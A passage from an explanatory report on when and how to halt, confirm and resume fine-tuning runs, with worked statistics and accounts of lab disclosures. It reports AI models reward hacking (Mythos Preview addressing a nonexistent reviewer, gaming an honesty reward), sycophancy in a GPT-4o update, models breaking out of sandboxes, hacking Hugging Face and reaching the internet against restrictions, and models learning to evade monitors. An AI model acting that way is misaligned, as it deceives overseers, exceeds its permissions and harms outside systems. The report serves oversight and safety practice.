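Laboratories already try to keep some monitoring signals out of training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that monitors for attempts to break out of a test environment. Before using a similar classifier during reinforcement learning, Anthropic modified it to avoid rewarding the model for evading it. The same document reports that several configuration mistakes in Anthropic's training software caused some runs to train on the model's written reasoning, which Anthropic tries to avoid because it can teach a model to hide how it really reasons. A rule against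 using held-out ratings in training may fail through similar mistakes, so it is safer to store the ratings where the training software cannot read them.

Secrecy makes a model harder to improve, because developers need to know what is wrong with it. The simplest solution is to collect two sets of ratings. The training team can study the development ratings freely, while the monitor keeps the held-out ratings and tells the team only to continue or pause. If the run halts, the monitor can release the relevant answers to help the team find the cause, and then stop using those prompts. The FDA allows exceptions to secrecy in trials where investigators expect severe side effects and need to watch for them continuously. A fine-tuning plan could likewise let the monitor report dangerous advice from the model to the team at once.

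### What laboratories have disclosed

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, although some of its expert testers had doubts. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including one that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users.

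OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. No evaluation before release specifically measured sycophancy. Some testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI trusted the measurements and finished releasing the update on 25 April. The new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and the next day it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

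Thumbs ratings were part of the new reward, and OpenAI also lists them among the results it examines when it tries a model on a small number of users, so those trials were unlikely to expose a model that had learned to please people. The testers' impressions were more independent of the reward and turned out to be a better guide.

This is only one case, and OpenAI did not report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that caused no trouble. The case is still a strong argument for letting testers order an extra check, which could have been small here. Suppose that on 15% of suitable prompts the new version agreed with the user's mistake and the old version did not, and that on 5% the reverse was true. By the formula for paired harm measures, a check of about 210 prompts would have had a 90% chance of detecting the difference. OpenAI has gone further and promised to block launches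 over behaviour problems, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the user trials look good.

That promise applies to launches. For training runs, OpenAI described a rule in August 2026, after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates. They pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of when the system detects something concerning.

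If the model has probably violated a critical security boundary, OpenAI's monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol model. It uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors.

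Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the procedure calls for an immediate pause once the 30 minutes are up. OpenAI's own wording, that the teams "are expected to pause", is a little weaker, and its post does not explain who decides if the teams disagree. The default is still worth copying because uncertainty leads to a pause. A rule based on human ratings would need a longer deadline. Half an hour may be enough to discover that the software swapped two checkpoints, but even the fastest kind of rating took half a day in the earlier cost example.

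Such a default also depends on careful reviewers. Anthropic uses automated monitors to flag faulty training environments (the tasks, tools and graders a model practises with). In August 2026 it disclosed that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of these flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. By spring 2026, Anthropic had been producing environments faster than it could vet them, and each flagged one needed a human decision. Overwork is a plausible explanation for the mistakes, but Anthropic did not say how many flags were wrongly dismissed or what jobs the reviewers held.

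Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. It also expects to work more closely with the environments' owners to make its monitoring more precise. The owners know their environments best but may want them back in use, so they are better placed to supply evidence than to decide whether to dismiss a flag.

A lenient reviewer can weaken a rule. Suppose a harm rule flags 90% of declining runs and 5% of healthy ones, and a reviewer then dismisses 90% of the false alarms but also 20% of the real ones. Together, the rule and reviewer would halt 72% of declining runs and 0.5% of healthy ones.

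| Who can dismiss an alarm | Declines that lead to a halt | Healthy runs halted |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 90% | 5% |
| One reviewer | 72% | 0.5% |
| Two reviewers, who must both agree | 86% | about 1% |

With one reviewer, missed declines rise from 10% to 28%. Requiring a second reviewer to agree removes most of that increase and still prevents most of the false halts. The last row assumes the two reviewers make mistakes independently, which is unlikely if they sit together or report to the same manager.

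Laboratories also publish safety frameworks, which explain how they will manage the most severe risks. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects its advice, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. A trial's committee advises its sponsor in a similar way, but the members of OpenAI's group are leaders of the company they advise. The framework can affect training because it requires safeguards during development, as well as before release, if a model reaches its "Critical" level of capability. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

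In its first framework, published in 2023, Anthropic explicitly promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI. It also promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer. A later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* kept that post and let staff report possible breaches anonymously. Anthropic introduced a third version in February 2026, partly to make its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026).

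These frameworks cover catastrophic or severe harm, such as from cyberattacks and biological weapons. A chat model whose explanations were becoming less accurate would probably not trigger any of them, so a company needs a separate rule about who may stop a run when quality declines.

No laboratory appears to have published a statistical boundary for halting a fine-tuning run that specifies the planned number of looks and the risk of a false halt. OpenAI's 30-minute rule sets a deadline for responding to an alarm, but OpenAI has not given the error rates of its alarm system. Anthropic's account of its monitors contains no numerical thresholds. Some companies may use statistical boundaries privately, but outsiders cannot check how well those boundaries work or whether the companies follow them.

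### Four ways to assign the authority

A company could authorize the training lead, a separate internal team, an outside committee or a piece of software to stop a run. The table compares these four options once the ratings have been collected.

| Who stops the run | Speed | Knowledge of the run | Independence | Secrecy of the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training lead | Minutes | Best | Least | None, because the lead must see them |
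| Separate internal team | Minutes to hours, if someone is on call | Good, with access to the training records | Moderate, because the employer is the same | Good, if the team keeps them from the trainers |
| Outside committee | Usually days | Limited to what the company shares | Greatest, though the company chooses and pays the members | Good inside the company, but outsiders learn confidential information |
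| Automatic halt | Seconds | Only what the rule measures | High during the run, but depends on who wrote the rule | Best, because nobody needs to see them |

The training lead may know things that others would miss, such as a change to the training data the night before a sudden drop in quality. This knowledge helps diagnose faults and makes the lead a good person to order an early pause. But the lead may also have promised a release date or designed the reward that is now failing. A lead who can see the held-out ratings can tune the model to them, even with good intentions.

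A separate internal team can respond almost as fast if it has a rota and access to the training records. If it monitors many runs, it will also learn what ordinary false alarms look like. But its members still work for the same executives and may own shares whose value depends on the next release. The company can reduce this pressure by having the team report to someone outside the training organisation and not linking its pay to launch dates. Anthropic's experience with dismissed flags suggests that the team also needs enough people to investigate its alarms properly.

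Outside members have the least to gain from continuing, and their agreement carries more weight with the public. Their main weakness is that they act slowly. Leaving the 64 GPUs in the earlier cost example idle for a week while the company arranged a meeting would waste about $32,000, more than the price of the whole run. For a similar problem in short trials, FDA's 2024 draft suggests building in pauses or using an independent monitor who can act quickly.

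Outside members may also struggle to interpret the results without knowing the company's data and methods, which the company may not want to share. The draft notes that some sponsors have one committee oversee a whole drug programme. A standing committee for all of a company's fine-tuning could gain experience in the same way. It would be more useful for approving the rules and reviewing past decisions than for responding to alarms at night.

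Software can pause the run as soon as the last rating arrives, before anyone can reinterpret the result or delay acting on it. Anthropic already uses automatic stops on a smaller scale in its evaluations. Anthropic says that when its classifier detects an attempt to escape the test environment, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

The objection to an automatic halt is that it reacts to a labelling mistake as it would to a real decline, and misses any harm that nobody thought to measure. For example, a rule based on OpenAI's evaluations and user trials would have let the GPT-4o update through. False halts are a smaller concern if the software only pauses the run. Idling 64 GPUs for a day costs about $4,600, so a 5% risk of a false one-day pause adds about $230 to the expected cost of a healthy run.

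Most companies would do best to combine these arrangements. Software pauses the run at the boundary, and a separate internal team that holds the ratings has one working day to look for a measurement fault. Two members of that team must agree before training can continue past the boundary, and they write down their reason before seeing any new ratings. The training lead and the testers can pause the run or request an extra look at any time, but they cannot overrule a pause triggered by the boundary. An outside committee or the board approves these rules before training starts and receives a report each time the internal team overrules such a pause.

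A company with five employees cannot staff all of this, but it can ask someone on another project to keep the held-out ratings. It can also set a rule before the run that the training lead needs that person's consent to continue after a result crosses the stopping boundary.

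## What to do once a boundary is crossed

Crossing a boundary pauses the run, but the result that triggered the pause may be wrong. The team should check the ratings and confirm the decline before changing anything. Otherwise, it may spend a week repairing a grader that was working.

### Saving the run and checking the ratings

The team should first save everything needed to restart training exactly where it stopped. Besides the model itself, this includes the training algorithm's running averages for each parameter, its place in the list of prompts and its schedule for step sizes. A run restarted without them can behave differently for reasons unrelated to the decline. The team should also keep the model's recent training answers and their scores, because these show what training was rewarding. OpenAI's guidelines for training its most advanced models call for records that nobody can alter,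 according to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

Next, someone checks whether anything besides the model changed between the latest look and earlier ones. Decoding settings, which control how the model turns its probabilities into text, are a good first check. If a wrong length limit cut off a tenth of the new checkpoint's answers and raters rejected all of those, its win rate would be 45% even if the checkpoint were exactly as good as the reference.

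A different mix of prompts can have a similar effect. If the new checkpoint wins 43% of coding comparisons and 53% of the rest, its win rate is 50% when coding makes up 30% of the prompts and 47% when it makes up 60%. The team can correct for this by recalculating the win rate with the planned proportions. The best way to check the raters is to look at the control comparisons between the reference and the starting model. If raters used to prefer the reference in 62% of these and now prefer it in 52%, the raters or their instructions have probably changed.

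The team should run the same checks after every look, including those with good results. If it searches for faults only when the result is bad, it will discard unlucky ratings and keep lucky ones. When it finds a fault, it should replace the whole affected batch, because picking out individual ratings would let it choose the result.

### Taking a fresh sample

Raters then judge the paused checkpoint again, using new prompts and new answers from both checkpoints. The raters should come from the same mix of people as before and should not know that they are checking an alarm.

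Requiring the second sample to cross the original boundary too would be a mistake. The earlier rule with 500 judgements per look and a 1% risk of a false halt at each stops training at a win rate of 44.8% or lower. A checkpoint with a true win rate of 45% crosses that line only 46% of the time, so a second test of the same kind would fail to confirm more than half of the real declines of that size.

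After an alarm, the team should resume fine-tuning only if new data show that any decline is acceptably small. With 1,050 new judgements and a minimum acceptable win rate of 45%, the observed win rate would have to be above 48.0%. A checkpoint as good as the reference passes this test 90% of the time, and one with a true win rate of 45% passes 2.5% of the time. If the result is 47%, the run stays paused, and the team can collect more judgements only if it set a maximum number beforehand and used a boundary that allows for the extra test.

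### Why the first result exaggerates the decline

The second calculation should exclude the judgements that triggered the halt, because a rule that halts only on bad results selects unlucky samples. The table shows the size of this effect for the rule with 500 judgements.

| True win rate | Chance of a halt | Average win rate observed when the rule halts | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 44.0% | 6.0 points |
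| 47% | 16% | 43.6% | 3.4 points |
| 45% | 46% | 43.1% | 1.9 points |
| 42% | 89% | 41.5% | 0.5 points |

The average win rate observed at a halt is almost the same whether the checkpoint's true win rate has fallen to 45% or has not fallen. A team that sees 44% therefore knows little about the size of the decline. Results at a halt overstate the decline most when the rule was unlikely to halt, so larger samples reduce the overstatement. With 1,300 judgements per look, the average observed win rate at a halt would be 44.7% if the true rate were 45%.

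The second sample will usually look better than the first, even if the decline is real. This can mislead a team that is testing a repair. Suppose the run halts at a win rate of 43%, the team changes the grader and trains again, and the new checkpoint scores 45%. The repair may have had no effect. The team should use the second, confirming sample to estimate the decline and compare the repaired model with that.

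After an early stop, a fine-tuning team still has both checkpoints and can collect more ratings. Trial statisticians have formulas for adjusting an estimate after an early stop because they cannot easily recruit more patients once a trial has closed.

### When to skip confirmation

A second sample is more useful when the alarm is more likely to be false. Suppose one checkpoint in five has declined to a 45% win rate and the rest are as good as the reference. With 500 judgements and the 1% limit, about 92% of alarms would be real. If only one checkpoint in 50 had declined, about half would be real.

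On the 64-GPU run from the earlier cost example, confirming an alarm costs $3,600, made up of $1,300 for 1,050 quick judgements and $2,300 for half a day of idle processors. If a rollback would discard two days of training, worth $9,200, skipping confirmation costs about $740 on average when 8% of alarms are false and $4,700 when half are. Confirmation is therefore worth the money only in the second case, if computing is all that matters. But acting on a false alarm also sends engineers looking for a fault that doesn't exist, and they may change a grader that works. Confirmation is therefore a sensible default, although the team can begin reading the answers while it waits.

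The team should roll back without waiting if the model has started giving dangerous advice, or if its answers are clearly broken, like the repeated headings in Yang and colleagues' runs. A very low win rate also needs no second sample. For example, 38% from 500 judgements is more than five standard errors below 50%, so chance is not a plausible explanation. A measurement fault could still explain it, and more ratings collected in the same way would repeat the fault, so the team should never skip the earlier checks.

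### Choosing the checkpoint to return to

Once a boundary is crossed, the reference checkpoint is the natural choice because it has already beaten an older model on fresh judgements. A later checkpoint might be better, but picking the one with the highest score would bring back the winner's curse, so the team would have to test its choice again before relying on it.

Going back to a slightly earlier checkpoint than necessary loses little of the gain. On the curve fitted earlier, where the gold score peaks at step 662 of 1,000, the checkpoint at step 500 has 97% of the peak gain and the one at step 250 has 75%. Not going back far enough is riskier, since a model may have begun to learn a bad habit before it became common enough for raters to notice. Wolf and colleagues found that damage persisted when each round of training continued from an overoptimised model.

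In February 2026, Anthropic rolled back three days of reinforcement learning on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs of reward hacking, which means earning reward by fooling the training process instead of doing the task. The model was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that had never mentioned a reviewer. Anthropic thinks this habit spread from training environments whose prompts did mention one. The model also kept gaming a reward for honesty by adding too many disclaimers. Anthropic resumed training from a checkpoint saved before the model had learned these habits, and changed the environments to keep it from learning them again.

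This is the clearest public example of a rollback during fine-tuning, but Anthropic described no human ratings or numerical threshold, and did not report whether the habits came back. Anthropic noticed specific behaviour, which is easier to trace than a general loss of quality. If software can count notes to an imaginary reviewer, the team can test the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Four tests are enough to find where the habit began among 15 saved checkpoints, provided it persists once learned.

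### Finding and repairing the cause

A rollback alone will usually lead to the same decline, because the grader still rewards whatever caused it. The team can start by looking for something shared by the answers that the grader scored highly but raters rejected. It can then test each suspected cause by ablation or resampling. In an ablation, the team repeats a short stretch of training with one ingredient removed, such as the reward for long answers. In resampling, it has the saved model answer the same prompts many times with one detail changed, such as the mention of a reviewer. OpenAI's guidelines reportedly recommend both methods for investigating serious misbehaviour.

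The first plausible explanation may be wrong, as Verma found after doubling the length limit. The team can quickly test a repaired grader by having it score the bad answers from the failed checkpoint. If it still scores them above the reference's answers, the grader is not fixed. Passing is weaker evidence that the repair worked, because the model may exploit a new weakness once training resumes.

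Repairing one task is not enough when the fault lies in how a company produces its training tasks. In April 2026 Anthropic froze all changes to its production reinforcement learning environments for about a month because of the vetting backlog and configuration mistakes described earlier. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. Each flagged environment had to be fixed and pass a rebuilt review before it could enter another training run. From then on, rewards and environments also had to follow an agreed specification.

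To see how much such flaws matter, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real environments that rewarded cheating. In simulated tests, the model tried to break out of its test environment, attacked other simulated systems and tampered with its own reward. Before this training, the same model did not misbehave as much, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. This is good evidence that faulty environments can cause serious harm, but all 80 were known to be faulty, so the experiment does not show what a mix in which 10% were faulty would do. The freeze did not remove every fault. Reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags, and Anthropic suspects that remaining flaws contributed to its security incidents that summer.

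### Restarting under a stated error budget

Before training resumes, the team should write down how many restarts it will allow and how much risk of error each one adds. With the geometric spending described earlier, the resumed run uses what is left of the original budget for false halts. If the run started with 5% and halted at the third look, 2.6% remains. The next look uses a fifth of that, about 0.5%, so training halts again if Z is about −2.6 or lower.

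Alternatively, the team can allow each restart a new 5% risk of a false halt. This keeps the rule sensitive, which is important just after a model has gone wrong, but two restarts could bring the total risk to 15%. That is tolerable if a false halt delays the work by only a day or two.

Missed declines are the greater danger after a restart, because if a team keeps trying new repairs, a bad version will eventually pass by luck. If the team accepts a 10% chance that at least one of three bad versions passes, each test can miss at most 3.5% of declines to a 45% win rate. This raises the sample needed for a single look from 1,050 judgements to about 1,430. If the last permitted restart also fails, the team should end the run and release either the reference checkpoint or nothing.

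The first look after a restart should come before the point where the last attempt went wrong, and the second should come soon after that point. If the team has replaced the grader, it should also repeat the closely spaced early looks.

### The training pauses of summer 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some reinforcement learning in summer 2026. Security incidents and a finding about one model's capabilities prompted these pauses, not a measured fall in quality. Unlike a decline in quality, a security breach needs no confirming sample, because one verified break-in shows that the safeguards failed. But the companies still had to decide when it was safe to resume, and a team has to make the same decision after a decline in quality.

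OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems and it found early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. During the pause, it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August because OpenAI wanted smaller runs to test its safeguards and provide more evidence that the model behaved as intended. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place, while some smaller experimental runs remained on hold.

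On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It would resume only after confirming it had closed the gap and testing the system with more simulated attacks, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Teams of AI agents then tried to break out and found other unknown flaws. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed these and resumed training on 1 October with internet access barred.

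The August requirements did not prevent a new breach within about three weeks after the large run restarted. Fixing the known fault is therefore a weak condition for resuming, and the September condition, which also required a search for other faults, was better. Someone other than the people who made the repairs should check the result. In a separate review, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found several flaws in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but BNN Bloomberg notes that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

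Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for unreleased models for several weeks after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The company told Mills and Sabin (2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*) that it needed time to deploy real-time monitoring and better isolate its test environments. By 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review and others for an updated monitor. A fine-tuning team could also restart in stages, beginning with the tasks whose graders have passed inspection, though it would have to allow for the changed mix of tasks.

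Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the pauses were a good first step, but he objected to "ad hoc decisions to slow down." He wants pacing that is predictable and outsiders can verify. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, said in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that market pressure would affect how long such efforts last.

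When OpenAI announced its pause in August, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities outpaced safety. OpenAI also told Axios that its measures were part of a broader tightening of standards, not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic had argued in mid-August that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed its existing safeguards. Two weeks later, it disclosed its own pause and called for a verifiable way to coordinate pacing across the industry. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, defended flexible pauses, arguing that a fixed delay may not give a laboratory enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard.

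Toner's argument justifies leaving the length of a pause open, but it does not answer Adler's complaint unless the laboratory also publishes the standard. OpenAI moved in that direction in late September with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. According to 卜, a colleague writes a dissent that looks for flaws in the safety argument, each senior reviewer can veto the run, and the plan is to pause every related run if a new flaw undermines the argument.

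Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that requiring safety cases will stop a dangerous model. Westover mainly discusses decisions to deploy models, and argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under heavy pressure to continue. A team faces the same pressure after a decline in quality, but it can at least set a numerical condition for resuming before it knows whether the model will meet it.

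## A complete plan worked through with numbers

Suppose a team fine-tunes a chat model for 1,000 steps, with interim looks at steps 200, 400, 600, 800 and 1,000. At each look, raters make 400 new, independent comparisons between the current checkpoint and the reference. The team halts the run if the checkpoint's win rate is below 44.2%. The plan is invented, so a real team should use its own prices and probabilities. Evenly spaced looks keep the arithmetic simple, but moving the first ones earlier would not change the error rates.

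### Error rates

The standard error of each win rate is 0.5/√400, or 2.5 points. A one-sided 1% limit lies 2.33 standard errors below 50%:

50 − 2.33 × 2.5 = 44.2

The team halts if the new checkpoint wins fewer than 177 of the 400 comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. If the model stays exactly as good as the reference, it has a 99% chance of passing each look, so the risk of a false halt over five looks is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%.

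At a true win rate of 40%, the standard error is 2.45 points. The limit is 4.2 points higher, or 1.71 standard errors, so one look has a 96% chance of detecting the decline. At 45%, the limit is 0.8 points lower than the true win rate, or 0.33 standard errors, so one look has only a 37% chance of detecting the decline.

| True win rate | Halted at the first look after the fall | By the second | By the third |
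|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| 47% | 13% | 24% | 34% |
| 45% | 37% | 60% | 75% |
| 40% | 96% | 99.8% | almost 100% |

The plan detects large falls quickly but usually needs more than one look to detect a five-point fall. If a five-point fall comes between the last two looks, the team has only one look left to detect it.

### How the choice of reference affects a slow decline

Suppose the model gets slightly worse throughout the run, so that each checkpoint wins 48% of comparisons with the one before it. If the losses add, the model's win rate against the starting model drops by two percentage points at every look.

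| Look | True win rate against the starting model | Halted by now, starting model as reference | Halted by now, previous checkpoint as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 6% | 6% |
| 2 | 46% | 28% | 12% |
| 3 | 44% | 66% | 18% |
| 4 | 42% | 94% | 23% |
| 5 | 40% | 99.7% | 28% |

If each checkpoint is compared with the previous one, the true win rate is 48% at every look, and the rule has a 6.3% chance of halting training each time. The chance of a halt over five looks is 1 − 0.937⁵, or 28%. In the other 72% of runs, the team finishes with a model that loses 60% of comparisons with the starting model.

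Adding the losses is a good approximation if every checkpoint has a single level of quality that determines how often it wins. The Bradley–Terry model, commonly used to rank chat models, makes this assumption, and under it five such losses give a win rate of 40.1%. Real preferences can also form cycles, in which model A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons*, found many cycles in three collections of comparisons. Those were mostly different models, and successive checkpoints may behave more regularly. But each checkpoint could in principle lose to the one before it while the last still ties with the starting model.

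In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated the same choice for diagnostic software that a manufacturer keeps updating. Each proposed update lowered either sensitivity or specificity by 2.5 percentage points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which one fell. After 200 rounds, sensitivity had dropped from 78.8% to 71.5% when the test compared each update with the last approved version, but only to 77.9% when it compared each update with the original version.

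In a second simulation, where the updates first improved and then alternated between getting worse and getting better, final sensitivity was lower with the original version as the reference (74.9%) than with the last approved one (80.1%). The invented plan has the same weakness if its reference never changes. Suppose the true win rates against the starting model are 54%, 58%, 54%, 50% and 46%. The team would halt in only 24% of such runs, nearly always at the last look. The team can do better by adopting a checkpoint as the new reference whenever its win rate is above 55.8%, which is as far above 50% as the halting limit is below it. A checkpoint with a true win rate of 58% passes that test 81% of the time. If the second checkpoint becomes the reference and differences in win rate add, the later checkpoints have win rates of 46%, 42% and 38% against it. The team then halts by the fourth look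 in 86% of runs and by the fifth in more than 99%.

In the slow decline, no checkpoint is likely to pass 55.8%, so the starting model stays in place and the figures in the table hardly change.

### Reversing the burden of proof

A stricter team might continue only if the ratings rule out a five-point fall at the one-sided 5% level. The observed win rate would then have to be above

45 + 1.645 × 2.5 = 49.1

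An unchanged model passes this test 64% of the time. It has to pass five times in a row, and 0.64⁵ is about 0.11, so the team would halt about 89% of sound runs.

With 860 judgements per look, the standard error falls to 1.7 points and the requirement falls to 47.8%, so an unchanged model passes each look 90% of the time. Even then, the team would halt 41% of sound runs within five looks. Limiting those halts to 5% of sound runs would take about 1,570 judgements per look, nearly four times as many as the original plan.

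The stricter rule halts far fewer runs when the model has improved. With 400 judgements and a true win rate of 55%, the team would halt only about 4% of runs. It could therefore use this rule, with the starting model as reference, when it expects a clear gain early in the run. The rule would also halt a run that merely holds steady, which may be acceptable if the team has no use for such a run.

### What the plan costs

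The cost of a judgement depends on how long it takes, who makes it and how many judgements the team has to discard. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato et al., 2025) found that people took an average of 419 seconds to compare two long answers. At $15 an hour, the rate *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) paid raters recruited through the website Prolific, each comparison costs about $1.75.

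Discarded work can more than double the price. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of how people and language models interpret "they", online workers nominally cost $40.98 per 100 examples. The researchers had to pay every worker but kept only some workers' answers, so 100 usable examples cost $93.33. Carefully recruited local students cost $68.75. Applying the online workers' increase to $1.75 gives about $4.

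Experts cost far more. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* reports that the company Mercor charges laboratories $60 to $200 an hour for doctors, lawyers and people with PhDs to grade answers. At $130 an hour, a seven-minute comparison costs about $15.

| | General raters, $4 each | Experts, $15 each |
|---|---|---|
| One look of 400 judgements | $1,600 | $6,000 |
| Five looks | $8,000 | $30,000 |
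| Five looks of 860, burden reversed | $17,200 | $64,500 |
| 1,050 judgements to confirm an alarm | $4,200 | $15,750 |

At the prices above, using general raters for most comparisons and experts for a few chosen at random would not save money. Matching the precision of 400 expert judgements would cost about $6,900 if the two groups agreed on 85% of comparisons and $6,200 if they agreed on 90%, compared with $6,000 for experts alone. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) studies how to combine cheap and expensive ratings, and finds that the benefit depends partly on how often the cheap raters are wrong. Sending experts the comparisons that general raters are likely to get wrong might work better than choosing at random.

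*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calculates the cost of training by multiplying the number of steps by the time per step, the number of GPUs and the hourly price per GPU. The invented run takes 900 seconds per step on 16 GPUs, which is close to what *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports for a model with 30 billion parameters. Its 1,000 steps therefore take 4,000 GPU-hours. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives the price customers were paying in October for the H100, a widely used chip. At that price, the run costs about $11,000, or $11 per step.

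Some runs cost even less. Based on measurements in *PocketRL* (Chung and Du, 2026), training a 27-billion-parameter model for 1,000 steps with small batches on eight H100s would cost between $1,000 and $3,400, depending on the software. Failed attempts raise the cost, and in *CantoneseLLM v2* they added 46% to the GPU-hours of the reinforcement learning stage.

Five looks by general raters therefore cost nearly three quarters as much as the training, and five looks by experts cost nearly three times as much. In a run of this size, the computing saved by stopping early cannot cover either cost, so the team has to decide what it would lose by releasing a worse model.

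### Weighing a false halt against a missed decline

Suppose a missed decline would cost the team $100,000 in lost customers and repeated work, and the team has no other test before release. One run in five falls to a 45% win rate, and the fall is equally likely to come at the start or just after any of the first four looks. The chance that the plan never detects the fall is 10% for the earliest, 63% for the latest, and 31% on average.

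A false halt costs $7,400 with general raters, made up of $4,200 for confirming judgements and about $3,200 for three days of idle GPUs. This leaves out the one case in ten in which a sound model also fails the confirming test. The expected costs per run are then:

- missed declines: 0.2 × 0.305 × $100,000 = $6,100
- false halts: 0.8 × 0.049 × $7,400 = $290
- training after the decline: 0.2 × 374 steps × $11 = $820

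Without any looks, the expected loss would be about $21,300. With general raters, the plan reduces that loss by about $14,100 and costs $8,000 in ratings, so it is worth buying. With experts, it would save about $13,600 but cost $30,000. On these assumptions, the plan pays for itself if a missed decline costs more than about $56,000 with general raters, or $218,000 with experts.

Missed declines account for most of the remaining loss, which suggests that the 44.2% limit is too strict. As *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) explains for tests that identify faulty devices, a stricter limit can raise the total expected cost. Grieve (2024), in *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors*, gives the error rates that minimise this cost for a single test:

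false halts = Φ(−ln ω/θ − θ/2)

missed declines = Φ(ln ω/θ − θ/2)

Here θ is the size of the decline in standard errors, which is 2 for a 45% win rate and 4 for 40%. The ratio ω is the loss from a false halt times the probability that the model is sound, divided by the loss from a missed decline times the probability that the model has declined. In Grieve's example, a drug trial has 64 patients per group and a false positive is three times as bad as a missed benefit. The best error rates are then 3.6% for false positives and 15.3% for missed benefits, instead of the conventional 2.5% and roughly 20%.

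At the first look of the invented plan, only 4% of runs have declined, and the team will have four more chances to catch a decline it misses. Missing a decline at this look costs about $20,600 on average, counting the extra training and the 16% probability of never catching the decline. This gives ω = 8.6 and a best false-halt rate of 1.9%, with a limit of 44.8%, which is close to the plan's limit.

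About 11% of the runs that reach the last look have already declined unnoticed, and a miss there costs the full $100,000. Now ω is about 0.6, and the best limit is about 48%, which would wrongly stop 23% of sound models. It would be better to keep the ordinary limit and add a separate test before release. Like the confirming test after an alarm, it would require 1,050 new judgements and a win rate above 48.0%.

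The team can also improve the earlier looks by collecting more ratings when a result is borderline. *Can expected error costs justify testing a hypothesis at multiple alpha levels* (2024) calculates the expected cost of tests that lead to different actions at different strengths of evidence. In the invented plan, if the win rate fell between 44.2% and 45.9%, the team could collect a second batch of 400 judgements on new prompts and halt if the win rate in that batch alone were also below 45.9%.

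With a sound model, only 4% of looks would need the second batch, so the average extra cost is $64 per look with general raters. The second batch raises the chance of catching a 45% win rate at one look from 37% to 54%, while the risk of a false halt over the run rises only from 4.9% to 5.9%.

### When fewer, larger looks do better

The team could also divide its 2,000 judgements differently. The next table gives the expected cost of missed declines and wasted training under the same assumptions, for the $11,000 run and for one that costs four times as much. The larger run would use 16,000 GPU-hours, as some experiments in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) did. The total risk of a false halt is about 5% in every row.

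| Looks | Fall to 45%, $11,000 run | Fall to 45%, $44,000 run | Fall to 40%, $11,000 run | Fall to 40%, $44,000 run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
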